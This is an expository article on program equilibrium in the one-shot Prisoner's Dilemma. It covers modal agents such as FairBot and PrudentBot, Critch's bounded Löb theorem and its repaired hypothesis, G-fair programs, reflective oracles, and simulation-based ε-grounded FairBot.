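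To treat CooperateBot and the original FairBot differently, an agent has to check how its opponent behaves towards some third program. *Masquerade*, an earlier agent of LaVictoire's, defected against CooperateBot but did not cooperate with the original FairBot. A later post, *Yet More Modal Combat*, proposes an agent that uses a weak and a strong theory and consults no third program. It defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with itself and with some FairBots, but not all. If the two theories are PA and PA+1, the theorem rules out cooperation with the original FairBot.

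### PrudentBot

PrudentBot uses DefectBot as the third program. It cooperates with Z if both of these hold:

- PA proves that Z cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that Z defects against DefectBot.

PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. Its second check is meant to identify opponents whose cooperation depends on what they can prove about the other player. CooperateBot fails this check because it also cooperates with DefectBot.

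FairBot should pass the test because it defects against DefectBot. But it defects only because its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails, and PA+1 can prove that the search fails while PA cannot. The formula in the table expresses "PA+1 proves φ" as "PA proves that Con(PA) implies φ".

When PrudentBot plays FairBot, PA proves that PrudentBot's second check succeeds, because PA proves that FairBot's cooperation with DefectBot is equivalent to □⊥. Only the first check remains, so PrudentBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that FairBot cooperates. Likewise, FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates. These are the same equations as for two FairBots, so both programs cooperate.

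The table shows this match world by world, next to a match with a variant of PrudentBot that uses PA for both checks. At each world, "PA proves φ" is true if φ holds at all earlier worlds, and "PA+1 proves φ" is true if φ holds at all earlier worlds except world 0.

| World | FairBot against DefectBot | Second check in PA+1 | PrudentBot, FairBot | Second check in PA | Variant, FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
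| 0 | C | passes | C, C | passes | C, C |
| 1 | D | passes | C, C | fails | D, C |
| 2 and later | D | passes | C, C | fails | D, D |

At world 0 everything counts as provable, so FairBot cooperates even with DefectBot there. Because of that one cooperation, the variant's check fails at every later world, and the variant defects from world 1 on. FairBot therefore finds no proof that the variant cooperates, and defects against it from world 2 on. PrudentBot's second check passes because it ignores world 0, and FairBot defects against DefectBot at every other world.

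Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot's first check succeeds. The second fails because it would require PA+1 to prove something false, so PrudentBot defects and gets 3. PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot if and only if □□⊥ holds, so PA+2 is the weakest theory in the tower that can prove that PrudentBot defects.

When PrudentBot plays against a copy of itself, its second check requires a proof in PA+1 that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates. Because DefectBot always defects, such a proof exists only if PA is inconsistent, which is written □⊥. PA+1 refutes □⊥, so the second check succeeds. The first checks then give the same pair of equations as before, and both copies cooperate.

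The table gives the payoff of the program on the left.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot needs its second theory to be stronger than its first. If both checks used PA+1, PrudentBot's defection against DefectBot would depend on a failed search through PA+1. PA+1 cannot prove that this search failed, so PrudentBot would again defect against itself. Duclaux and colleagues observe that once the searches have a length limit, there is no stronger theory to move to, only a larger search budget.

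A gap of one step between the theories used in PrudentBot's two checks excludes some reasonable partners. The agent from the forum discussion, which cooperates if and only if □□b, is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. Its cooperation with DefectBot is equivalent to □□⊥. To refute □□⊥, PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do, so PrudentBot and the other agent both defect. If the second check used PA+2, PrudentBot would cooperate with this agent. LaVictoire and colleagues remark that using a much stronger theory in the second check allows more partners without reducing safety, since the first check alone prevents exploitation.

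The forum post *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* points out that FairBot against PrudentBot is also a *strong* Nash equilibrium, meaning that the two players cannot do better even by changing their programs together. Mutual defection in the ordinary game is not a strong Nash equilibrium, because both players would gain by switching to cooperation.

### Calculating matches by machine

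LaVictoire credits the discovery of PrudentBot partly to a Haskell program, written by Barasz and Herreshoff, that computes the outcome of a match from the two agents' formulas without searching through proofs. The group found nothing better than Masquerade until they had this program. Researchers came to call such matches "modal combat", which is also the title of an encyclopedic introduction to them.

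In 2026, A. M. Berns formalised modal agents in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Duclaux and colleagues describe this library, ModalAgents, as the closest work to their own. ModalAgents deals with unbounded provability, so it has no proof lengths, and it also lacks an evaluator for running matches. By contrast, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, also from 2026, formalises nine programs with bounded searches and contains machine-checked proofs of what they do against each other.

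### No modal agent is best

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all four agents in the payoff table. But no program gets the highest possible payoff against every opponent, because for any program X, there can be an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues asked whether some weaker notion of "best" might make sense among modal agents, and found three difficulties.

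*TrollBot* cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 0. More generally, if two modal agents X and Y act differently against some modal agent W, then another modal agent cooperates with X and defects against Y. This agent cooperates if it finds a proof, in a sufficiently strong theory PA+n, that its opponent acts toward W as X does.

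**Modal agents cannot distinguish JustBot from FairBot.** *JustBot* cooperates with a program if PA proves that the program cooperates with *FairBot*. FairBot uses the same condition, so the two are behaviourally equivalent. Suppose a program E cooperates only with the exact text of FairBot. JustBot proves that E cooperates with FairBot, so it cooperates with E, which defects and gets 3 points. A modal agent cannot do this, because it treats JustBot and FairBot alike and FairBot is unexploitable. Ignoring differences in code makes cooperation between modal agents robust, but here it limits them to 2 points.

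**Every modal agent checks only a limited part of the chain of worlds.** *WaitFairBot_K* cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that its opponent cooperates. Although PA+K is in fact consistent, the consistency condition is false at worlds 0 to K of the chain, so WaitFairBot_K defects there against every opponent, as DefectBot does.

For any modal agent X that defects against DefectBot, there is a K for which X and WaitFairBot_K fail to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues left out the proof but sketched how to find it. X defects against DefectBot at every world from some point on, and we can choose K beyond that point. X's action at world K depends only on how its opponents behave at earlier worlds, where WaitFairBot_K is indistinguishable from DefectBot, so X defects against WaitFairBot_K at world K. But PA+K can prove X's cooperation only if X cooperates at world K and every later world.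 WaitFairBot_K therefore never finds its proof, so the two fail to cooperate.

For each K, a FairBot that searches PA+(K+1) cooperates with WaitFairBot_K and still defects against DefectBot. But no single modal agent can do both for every K.

Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot or a JustBot unless someone had built it on purpose. They consider PrudentBot "good enough" for the agents one might expect to encounter, and leave open whether "best" can still be usefully defined.

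A reader of LaVictoire's announcement found a less contrived opponent, "pseudo tit-for-tat", against which PrudentBot does poorly. Level 0 of this program is CooperateBot. At each higher level N, it simulates its opponent's match against level N − 1 and copies the opponent's move. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot, and PrudentBot defects in return. Both also defect at every higher level, so PrudentBot gets 3 at level 0 and 0 after that, while FairBot gets 2 at every level.

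An agent that reaches mutual cooperation at the high levels has to lose points at the lowest level where it cooperates. If this is level 0, it gives up the extra point it could get by defecting against CooperateBot. At any other level, its opponent copies the agent's defection from the level below, so the agent gets −1. The value of PrudentBot's caution therefore depends on which opponents are common.

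### Does the design decide the outcome in advance?

A critic can fairly object that FairBot's designers settled the result by making cooperation the response to finding a proof. The people who introduced the agent with the oracle made the same point in 2011 about their own solutions for players with different algorithms. A reversed FairBot would defect if PA proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperate. If d and e are the sentences that two such programs defect, then d ↔ □e and e ↔ □d, so both defect by the same use of Löb's theorem.

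Löb's theorem thus favours whichever action the programs take when they find a proof. LaVictoire attributes the asymmetry to both FairBots looking for the same outcome, so that a proof that one cooperates leads to a proof that the other does. No matching argument exists for defection, because a FairBot defects only when its search fails, and the theory cannot prove that the search fails.

The payoffs do give a designer a reason to prefer FairBot to its reversal. Cooperating is the risky action because it can lead to −1. FairBot is biased towards cooperation, but it is guaranteed to avoid that payoff because it cooperates only when it has proved that its opponent will cooperate. The reversed program has no such guarantee, since it cooperates whenever it fails to prove that its opponent will defect. For example, an opponent that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent will defect, but PA cannot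 prove this, so the reversed program cooperates and gets −1.

But the designer does this reasoning, not FairBot, which contains no payoffs and would play the same way if mutual cooperation were worth less than mutual defection. LaVictoire called the result an illustration of "Hofstadterian superrationality in action", with agents that cooperate for reasons other than being clones. The agents do cooperate for other reasons, but it is harder to accept that they are superrational, because in the symmetry argument each player compares the two outcomes in which both act alike and picks the better one. FairBot never makes that comparison. Slepnev and Nesov's agent does, but it could not handle a change in the order of two checks.

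The objection has more force in games where the designers have no obvious outcome to agree on. Suppose two players each get 1 if they both go left or both go right, and otherwise get nothing. One program goes left if it proves that the other goes left, and otherwise goes right. The other program goes right if it proves that the first goes right, and otherwise goes left. Each is searching for a proof that the other's search fails. Neither finds one, so the first goes right, the second goes left, and both get nothing. Two copies of either program would have coordinated.

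Barasz and colleagues listed games of this kind among their open problems. They noted that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a problem of coordination or bargaining, but they did not show how to solve that problem. Even for the Prisoner's Dilemma, they answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether their theorems imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a single round. They explained that the programs need a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and that any version that halts needs computations far too long to carry out.

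## 2016 to 2019: Löb's theorem for searches with a budget

The FairBot of the 2013 workshop is not a usable program, because its search may never end. FairBot_k solves this problem by searching within a budget. But Löb's theorem, which explains why two FairBots cooperate, shows only that a proof exists and puts no limit on its length. Slepnev had argued in 2010 that the proof would fit within a budget, but his argument had a gap.

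### Why a limit might break the argument

Critch (2016) asked what FairBot_k does against itself when k is large. The code seems to give only a circular answer, because FairBot_k cooperates if it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that FairBot_k cooperates.

FairBot_k cooperates, though many people would expect it to defect. According to Duclaux and colleagues, the intuition is that cooperation seems to require a proof that FairBot_k proves that FairBot_k proves, and so on without end, which could not fit into k symbols. Others guessed correctly. In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalled that a number of people had told him they expected bounded agents to behave like unbounded ones. He had never seen a satisfactory proof and was suspicious, because when people believe something but haven't written it up, the reason is sometimes that it is false. Related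 work on proof lengths by the logician Pavel Pudlák did not quite apply to programs whose code mentions the length of the proofs written about them.

There are good reasons for suspicion. The most obvious bounded version of Löb's theorem would be that if PA proves □ₖφ → φ for some particular k, then PA proves φ. This is false, because PA proves □ₖφ → φ for *every* sentence φ and every particular k:

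- If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, PA proves φ, and the implication follows.
- If φ has no such proof, PA can confirm this by going through finitely many strings. It therefore proves ¬□ₖφ, and the implication follows again.

With 0 = 1 as φ, the supposed theorem would make PA inconsistent.

Critch avoided this by treating k as a parameter and requiring a single proof that covers every k. Checking the strings one by one doesn't produce such a proof, because each k needs a new and longer check. For 0 = 1, a single proof would have to establish Con(PA), the statement that no k allows a proof of a contradiction, and PA cannot prove Con(PA).

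Each step of Löb's argument also makes the proof longer. If ψ has a proof of ℓ symbols, PA can prove that it does, but this second proof has to check the first. If the final proof ends up longer than k symbols, FairBot_k will never find it.

### The bounded theorem and its assumptions

Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, such as "FairBot_k cooperates with itself", and let f be a computable function that sets a length limit for each k.

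**Parametric bounded Löb theorem.** Suppose that f grows fast enough and that PA proves, for all k at once, "if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p[k]". Then there is a number k̂ such that PA proves p[k] for all k > k̂.

"Fast enough" depends on how many symbols it takes to write k. In binary this is about lg k, the logarithm of k to base 2, so a budget of a billion takes 30 digits. The limit f(k) must eventually exceed c × lg k for every constant c. The functions k and √k both qualify, but 50 × lg k does not.

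The theorem also depends on how the theory writes its proofs. Duclaux and colleagues list four assumptions that Critch's proof makes about this:

- The theory can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about lg k symbols. Gödel's notation, which writes a number as a row of S's before a 0, would need more than k symbols, so a sentence mentioning k would already be too long for a search with budget k.
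- A proof can introduce abbreviations, so that it doesn't have to repeat long expressions in full.
- The theory can check its own proofs cheaply. If φ has a proof of ℓ symbols, then the theory proves that it does, in a proof at most some fixed number of times longer than ℓ.

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, raised the early objection that PA has models containing objects larger than every ordinary number, and that an agent reasoning in PA cannot tell whether it is in such a model. If k̂ were one of these objects, the theorem would not apply to any FairBot_k that someone could build.

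But the claim that k̂ exists is made in the ordinary mathematics we use to reason *about* PA, so k̂ is an ordinary number, and PA's theorem contains its numeral. FairBot_k doesn't work inside a model either, since it only checks finite strings. PA is sound, so p[k] is true for every ordinary k above k̂. Stevens's worry still points to a limitation, because the theorem gives no indication of how large k̂ is.

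### Following the lengths

The proof follows Löb's, with a length limit on each box. In the case needed for FairBot_k, f(k) = k, the argument uses four lengths, where c is a constant independent of k. The last column gives their sizes for c = 1,000 and k = 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

| Name | Length | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | c × lg k | 10⁷ |
| h | (lg k)² | 10⁸ |
| m | c × h | 10¹¹ |
| k | k | about 10³⁰¹⁰ |

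In the next table, □ₕψ means that ψ has a proof of at most h symbols, and the other subscripts work the same way. The sentences p and ψ both depend on k. Each line has a single proof that covers every k in its range.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ₕψ → p) | Diagonal lemma, which supplies ψ |
| 2 | □ₐ(ψ → (□ₕψ → p)) | Line 1 has one fixed proof, and applying it to a particular k adds a few copies of k's numeral |
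| 3 | □ₕψ → □ₘ(□ₕψ → p) | Joining a proof of ψ to the proof in line 2 |
| 4 | □ₕψ → □ₘ□ₕψ | PA can check a proof of h symbols using about c × h symbols |
| 5 | □ₕψ → □ₖp, for k > k₀ | Joining the proofs in lines 3 and 4 gives a proof of p with about 2m symbols, which is less than k |
| 6 | □ₕψ → p, for k > k₀ | Line 5 and the assumption that □ₖp → p |
| 7 | ψ, for k > k₀ | Line 6 and line 1, right to left |
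| 8 | □ₕψ, for k > k̂ | Line 7 has one fixed proof of N symbols, and applying it to a particular k takes about N + c × lg k symbols, which is less than h |
| 9 | p, for k > k̂ | Lines 6 and 8 |

The budget k enters only at line 5. The longest proof mentioned before then has about 2m symbols. This is a constant multiple of (lg k)², so it is less than k once k is large enough.

Line 8 corresponds to the doubtful step 11 of Slepnev's argument, where raising the limit might have lengthened the proof. Here ψ describes the limit with the formula (lg k)², which uses the same few symbols for every k. N therefore doesn't depend on k, and however large N is, h exceeds N + c × lg k once k is large enough.

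The choice of h is flexible, but h has to outgrow lg k for line 8 to hold, and the work of checking a proof of h symbols has to stay well below k for line 5 to hold. If the limit is another function f(k), it replaces k in line 5. The growth condition is needed because a suitable h must fit between lg k and f(k).

### FairBot_k against itself

Let p[k] be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k". If p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates, so p[k] is true. This implication follows from the code of FairBot_k in the same way for every k, so PA proves it for all k at once. The bounded theorem then implies that PA proves p[k] for all k > k̂, so both copies cooperate for all such k.

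The proof the copies find is short compared with the budget. PA has one fixed proof of the general statement about all k > k̂, and applying it to a particular k adds about c × lg k symbols. Suppose the fixed proof is a million symbols long and c is 100. With a budget of a billion symbols, the copies need a proof of about 1,003,000 symbols, roughly a thousandth of the budget. Doubling the budget adds only 100 symbols to the proof.

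The proof describes FairBot_k's search once, in general terms, and uses only the fact that the search succeeds if a short enough proof exists. It doesn't reproduce the search, which covers an astronomical number of strings, or contain a chain of nested proofs, so it avoids the regress that seemed to rule out cooperation.

The theorem does not cover budgets below k̂, and very small budgets give a different result. In the system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is always at least as long as the sentence it proves. The sentence that FairBot₁₀ tries to prove has more than ten symbols, so the agent finds no proof and defects against itself.

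FairBot_k is unexploitable at every budget, for the same reason as FairBot. The journal version of the paper, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch 2019), notes that such agents can do better than any correlated equilibrium of the original game. In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted device recommends an action to each player, and neither gains by ignoring it. Such a device cannot bring about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player always gains by ignoring a recommendation to cooperate.

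Bounded Löb can also lead to defection. DIMCID(k), a program from the 2022 paper by Critch and colleagues, defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. They stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every program once k is large enough:

1. Let p be "DIMCID(k) defects". If p is true, then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is also true, because DIMCID(k) does not cooperate.
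2. A proof of p therefore gives a slightly longer proof of the sentence that DIMCID(k) is looking for, and finding that proof makes it defect.
3. So PA proves that if p has a short enough proof, then p. By the bounded theorem, PA proves p for every large k.

This does not depend on the opponent's behaviour. The proof that DIMCID(k) finds is spurious, like the proofs that misled the agent in the 5-and-10 problem, so limiting the length of proofs does not prevent spurious ones.

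### Different code and different budgets

Two copies of FairBot_k would act alike in any case. Critch's second theorem covers pairs of programs that differ.

Two FairBots can defect against each other simply because their budgets differ. Suppose the first has a budget of a million symbols and the second has a budget of n, where n has two million binary digits. The first program searches for a proof of "FairBot_n cooperates with me". That sentence contains n, so it is longer than a million symbols, and the first program can't prove it within its budget and defects. Since the first program defects, there is no proof that it cooperates for the second to find, so the second defects too.

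Critch's solution was to let the budget depend on the length of the opponent's code. Write |B| for the number of symbols in B's code, and let G be an increasing function. A program A_k is *G-fair* if PA proves the following for every k and every opponent B:

*If "B cooperates with A_k" has a proof of at most k + G(|B|) symbols, then A_k cooperates with B.*

The extra G(|B|) term lets A_k search proofs long enough to describe its opponent, B. FairBot_k becomes G-fair if it searches proofs of up to k + G(|B|) symbols instead of k.

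Let A_m and B_n be G-fair programs with budget parameters m and n, each written in binary in its program's code. Let q be the sentence "A_m and B_n cooperate with each other".

1. Suppose q has a proof of L symbols. Adding one step gives a proof that B_n cooperates with A_m, and adding a different step gives a proof that A_m cooperates with B_n. Each step costs about c × (lg m + lg n) symbols.
2. If the first of these proofs has at most m + G(|B_n|) symbols, A_m cooperates, because it is G-fair. If the second has at most n + G(|A_m|) symbols, B_n cooperates.
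3. PA can follow this reasoning for all m and n at once. So it proves that if q has a proof of at most L symbols, then q, where L is the smaller of the two budgets minus the cost in step 1.
4. A single number can encode the pair (m, n), so the bounded theorem applies as long as L grows fast enough. It does if G outgrows every fixed multiple of its argument: m outgrows c × lg m, and G(|B_n|) outgrows c × lg n. The same holds with the roles exchanged.

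There is therefore a threshold r such that A_m and B_n cooperate whenever m and n are both above r, even if m and n are far apart. In the earlier example, the first program now has room to write down its opponent's budget, and the two cooperate if both budgets are above r.

The programs can have different authors, comments and programming languages. They can also go through the proofs in different orders, because the definition depends only on whether a short enough proof exists. The two versions of Slepnev and Nesov's agent failed to act because they made two checks in opposite orders, whereas a G-fair program only has to respond to one kind of proof.

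The definition also does not specify what a program does when it finds no proof. CooperateBot is G-fair because it always cooperates, so although G-fairness guarantees cooperation with other G-fair programs, it does not protect against exploitation. FairBot has that protection because it also defects when its search fails.

PrudentBot is not G-fair, because it defects against CooperateBot even though CooperateBot provably cooperates. Whether a bounded PrudentBot can cooperate with FairBot_k depends on the resources needed to prove that a search fails. The copy program is also not G-fair, because it defects against any program whose text differs from its own. A program that behaves fairly is G-fair only if PA proves that it does. This proof is part of the fixed overhead that determines r, so writing a fair program in an obscure way may raise the threshold.

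All this replaces the symmetry argument's vague requirement that the players be in the same position. A_m and B_n must each respond to a certain kind of proof by cooperating, and this response must be provable. They don't have to resemble each other, and the argument doesn't first establish that they act alike. As with unbounded FairBots, the designers built the preference for cooperation into the agents' response to the proof.

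### The condition missing from the published theorem

In July 2026, Levine was using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to audit a list of open problems when the model found a gap in Critch's published proof and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on 28 July. Levine calls the condition that the theorem requires "internal domination".

One function dominates another if it is larger from some point on. The proof above uses this in line 5, where the budget exceeds 2m, and in line 8, where h exceeds N + c × lg k. Since each line is something that PA proves, PA must be able to prove these inequalities, in addition to their being true. The word "internal" adds this requirement.

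The theorem fails without this condition. For example, let p[k] be the statement "no number below k encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA", and let f(k) be k if p[k] is true and 0 if it is false. A machine can compute f(k) by checking finitely many numbers. Since PA is consistent, f(k) is always k, so f grows fast enough.

1. PA proves "if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p[k]", for all k. If p[k] is true, there is nothing to show. If it is false, then f(k) is 0, and no proof has 0 symbols.
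2. Without the extra condition, the theorem would then say that PA proves p[k] for all k above some k̂.
3. This would mean that PA proves that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction, which is Con(PA). By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA doesn't prove it.

The argument fails at line 5. We know that f(k) is always k, but PA cannot rule out that f drops to 0 at some point and stays there, so it cannot prove that f(k) exceeds 2m for all large k.

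The result that FairBot_k cooperates with itself still holds, because its budget is k and PA can prove by elementary arithmetic that k overtakes any fixed multiple of (lg k)². The budgets of G-fair programs depend on G, so the theorem about them requires PA to be able to prove that G outgrows the lengths in the argument. PA can prove this for a simple function such as G(ℓ) = ℓ², but an artificial G like the f in the example could grow fast enough without PA being able to prove it.

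### A proved bound on the cost of checking

Critch's fourth assumption, that a theory can check its own proofs at a cost proportional to their length, was harder to justify. Levine notes that *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* contains a Lean proof of a version of the theorem, but for a specially designed proof calculus. Duclaux and colleagues later proved the theorem in Lean for a more standard system, PA with two added constants that name the actions.

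Two of Critch's assumptions hold by construction in this system: it can express every computable function because it extends PA, and it represents numbers in binary. The proof doesn't use abbreviations, so it doesn't need the third assumption. Duclaux and colleagues replaced the fourth with a weaker bound, which they proved: if φ has a proof of ℓ symbols, the system can prove that it does, using a number of symbols that grows no faster than a degree-16 polynomial in ℓ.

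A bound of degree 16 is much worse than a proportional one. Up to a constant factor, doubling the length of a proof could multiply the work of checking it by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. But the argument applies the bound only to proofs of about h symbols, not to proofs of k symbols. If h is (lg k)², the bound on the work becomes a multiple of (lg k)³² instead of (lg k)², and k still eventually outgrows it.

The weaker bound does affect the budget that the argument requires. Even ignoring all constants, (lg k)³² stays above k until k reaches 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. This is not an estimate of the true threshold, because sixteen is only an upper bound on the degree and another choice of h would give a different figure. But it shows that we may learn little about usable budgets from a proof that works "for all sufficiently large k".

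The proof of the polynomial bound takes up about 96,000 of the formalization's roughly 159,000 lines of Lean, most of which AI agents wrote. Until that proof was complete, the bounded theorem and FairBot_k's cooperation with itself depended on an unproved assumption about how much work checking takes. Both results now hold in this system without that assumption.

### How large must the budget be?

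Duclaux and colleagues prove that a threshold exists but do not compute it, even for some much simpler matches. For example, they show that FairBot_k cooperates with CooperateBot for all large enough k by proving that the required proof exists, without writing it out or measuring its length. By contrast, soundness alone implies that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, so this result holds at every budget and does not depend on proof lengths.

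Levine lists the size of the threshold as an open problem, starting with Löb's theorem itself. Suppose a theory proves □P → P in k symbols, where the box has no length limit. How long might the shortest proof of P be, given k and the length of P? Löb's argument builds a proof of the auxiliary sentence ψ that contains the given proof of □P → P, then proves □ψ by checking that whole proof inside the theory. This check probably accounts for most of the length, so the answer depends heavily on how many symbols internal checking takes. Levine asks for a polynomial bound in one standard system with every constant stated, which would give an explicit budget where the theorem now shows only that one exists.

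Calculating a value of k above which two copies of FairBot_k cooperate requires choosing a particular system and encoding, establishing internal domination there, and then using the repaired cooperation argument. PA can easily prove that k eventually exceeds the required lengths. The difficult part is finding every constant, including the length of the fixed proof, and determining how large k must be for this to hold.

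Levine also suggests running bounded proof searches in a much weaker system for two specific programs and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for longer programs would show whether the threshold grows polynomially with the length of their code.

No one has yet found an explicit threshold, so a designer who submits FairBot_k cannot tell from the theorem whether a particular k is large enough. If k is too small, two copies of FairBot_k may both run out of proofs to check, defect, and get 0, even though each can see that the other is identical.

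## 2015 to 2025: other ways for programs to reason about each other

A program that relies on proofs needs a large enough budget, and it may find no usable proof when its opponent's action depends on a failed search. Researchers have tried to avoid these problems with programs that consult a new kind of oracle, run the opponent's code, try to prove a different sentence, or assign a probability to the opponent's action.

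### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

Unlike the oracle in Slepnev's model, which reported what PA proves, the one Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) designed in *Reflective Oracles* reports what programs do, including programs that consult the same oracle. A halting oracle, which reports whether an ordinary program ever stops, is not enough for this. A machine with a halting oracle can predict ordinary machines, but generally not other machines with halting oracles.

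A question to a *reflective oracle* consists of a machine M, which must halt with probability one and return 0 or 1, and a probability p. The oracle follows three rules:

- If M returns 1 with probability above p, the answer is 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability below p, the answer is 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the answer may be random.

The third rule deals with self-contradiction. Suppose M asks the oracle about itself with p = 1/2, then returns the opposite of the answer, so any fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers 1 with probability 1/2, M also returns 1 with probability 1/2, and the rules allow random answers in that case. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle obeys the rules for all questions at once.

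A bounded proof search always halts, so the oracle can report its failure without a failure certificate. An unbounded search that fails never halts, so a question about it is not permitted, and the rules do not constrain the oracle's answer.

Fallenstein and colleagues used the oracle to build agents that compare the payoffs of two actions while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed. Each agent has a machine E that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₁ and u₀ are the payoffs of actions 1 and 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent queries the oracle on whether E returns 1 with probability above 1/2, and takes the action that matches the answer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, our payoffs of −1, 0, 2 and 3 become 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 on this scale. If action 1 is to defect, u₁ − u₀ is 0.25 whatever the opponent does, so E returns 1 with probability 0.625 and the agent defects, even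 against an exact copy of itself.

Such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that makes them play it, so the oracle determines which equilibrium occurs. Suppose two players each get 1 if both go left or both go right. One reflective oracle sends both players left and another sends both right. A third gives each player a random answer, and because separate calls to the oracle are independent, the players go in different directions half the time. Identical code therefore no longer guarantees identical actions, even when both players ask the oracle the same question.

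No program can replace the oracle completely. If one could, a machine could estimate how likely that program was to answer 1 about the machine itself, and then do whatever made the answer wrong. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves something weaker by using reflective oracles to construct strategies that a machine can approximate ever more closely, although there may be no way to tell how close an approximation is. Some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even when the players do not know the game.

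### Running the opponent's code

If two programs each begin by running the other, neither finishes, as Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this, the *ε-grounded FairBot*, where ε is a small positive probability:

1. With probability ε, cooperate at once.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy its action.

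When two copies meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. Eventually one run cooperates without starting another. Each earlier run copies that action, so both players cooperate.

With ε = 0.05, a chain of simulations has more than n runs with probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability tends to 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability one. The expected number of runs is 1/0.05 = 20, including the original run. The computer works out each player's action separately, so a match takes 40 runs on average. No fixed number of runs is certain to be enough, but the chance that a chain needs more than 100 is about 0.6%.

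The program pays for this by sometimes cooperating with a defector. Suppose its opponent cooperates with probability p. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. In our payoff table, each player gains 3 if the other cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating, so the opponent's average payoff is

3(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

If ε is at most 2/3, no p does better than p = 1, where the payoff is 2, so two of these programs form a program equilibrium. A smaller ε gives better protection against DefectBot but makes the chain longer.

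| ε | Expected runs per chain | DefectBot's average payoff | ε-grounded FairBot's average payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.50 | −0.50 |

Unlike the simulating program, the original FairBot is guaranteed never to get −1. But a program can run an opponent that it could prove nothing about. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a large neural network.

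A program that simulates its opponent runs the opponent's search and observes the result, so it doesn't need a proof that the search fails. If the opponent is FairBot_k and its search fails, the simulation must check every string of up to k symbols. If the opponent's search is unbounded and fails, the simulation never ends.

### Simulators against proof-searchers

Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* examines whether the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with programs that search for proofs. Let f be the statement "FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot", and g the statement "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot, whatever its random numbers are".

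1. By FairBot's definition, PA proves □g → f.
2. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates at once or copies FairBot, so PA proves f → g.
3. Together these give □g → g, so by Löb's theorem PA proves g.

FairBot finds the proof, and both programs cooperate. PA can represent the randomness as a string of input bits. If ε = 2⁻ⁿ, the program cooperates immediately when the first n bits are all 0, so the proof needs only two cases, depending on whether those bits are all 0.

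PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot only with probability 1 − ε, so the original PrudentBot defects against it. Oesterheld changed the requirement to a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε (0.95 when ε is 0.05).

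This second check needed PA+1 against FairBot, but here PA is enough. The ε-grounded FairBot defects because it runs DefectBot and gets defection as the output. This is a finite computation, so PA can prove its result. In this respect, an opponent that simulates is easier to reason about than one that searches for proofs.

The note also covers CIMCIC, a program from Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". That statement follows directly from the opponent's code when the opponent is the ε-grounded FairBot, so Löb's theorem is not needed for this match. Any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, the modified PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate if ε is at most 2/3 and θ is at most 1 − ε. The note mostly leaves out proof lengths, so it gives no budgets for programs that halt.

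Oesterheld finds the result reassuring about how robust these programs are. But he told Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that robustness in this field is an intuitive idea without a formal definition. He said the lack of one surprised a game theorist who visited his conference poster.

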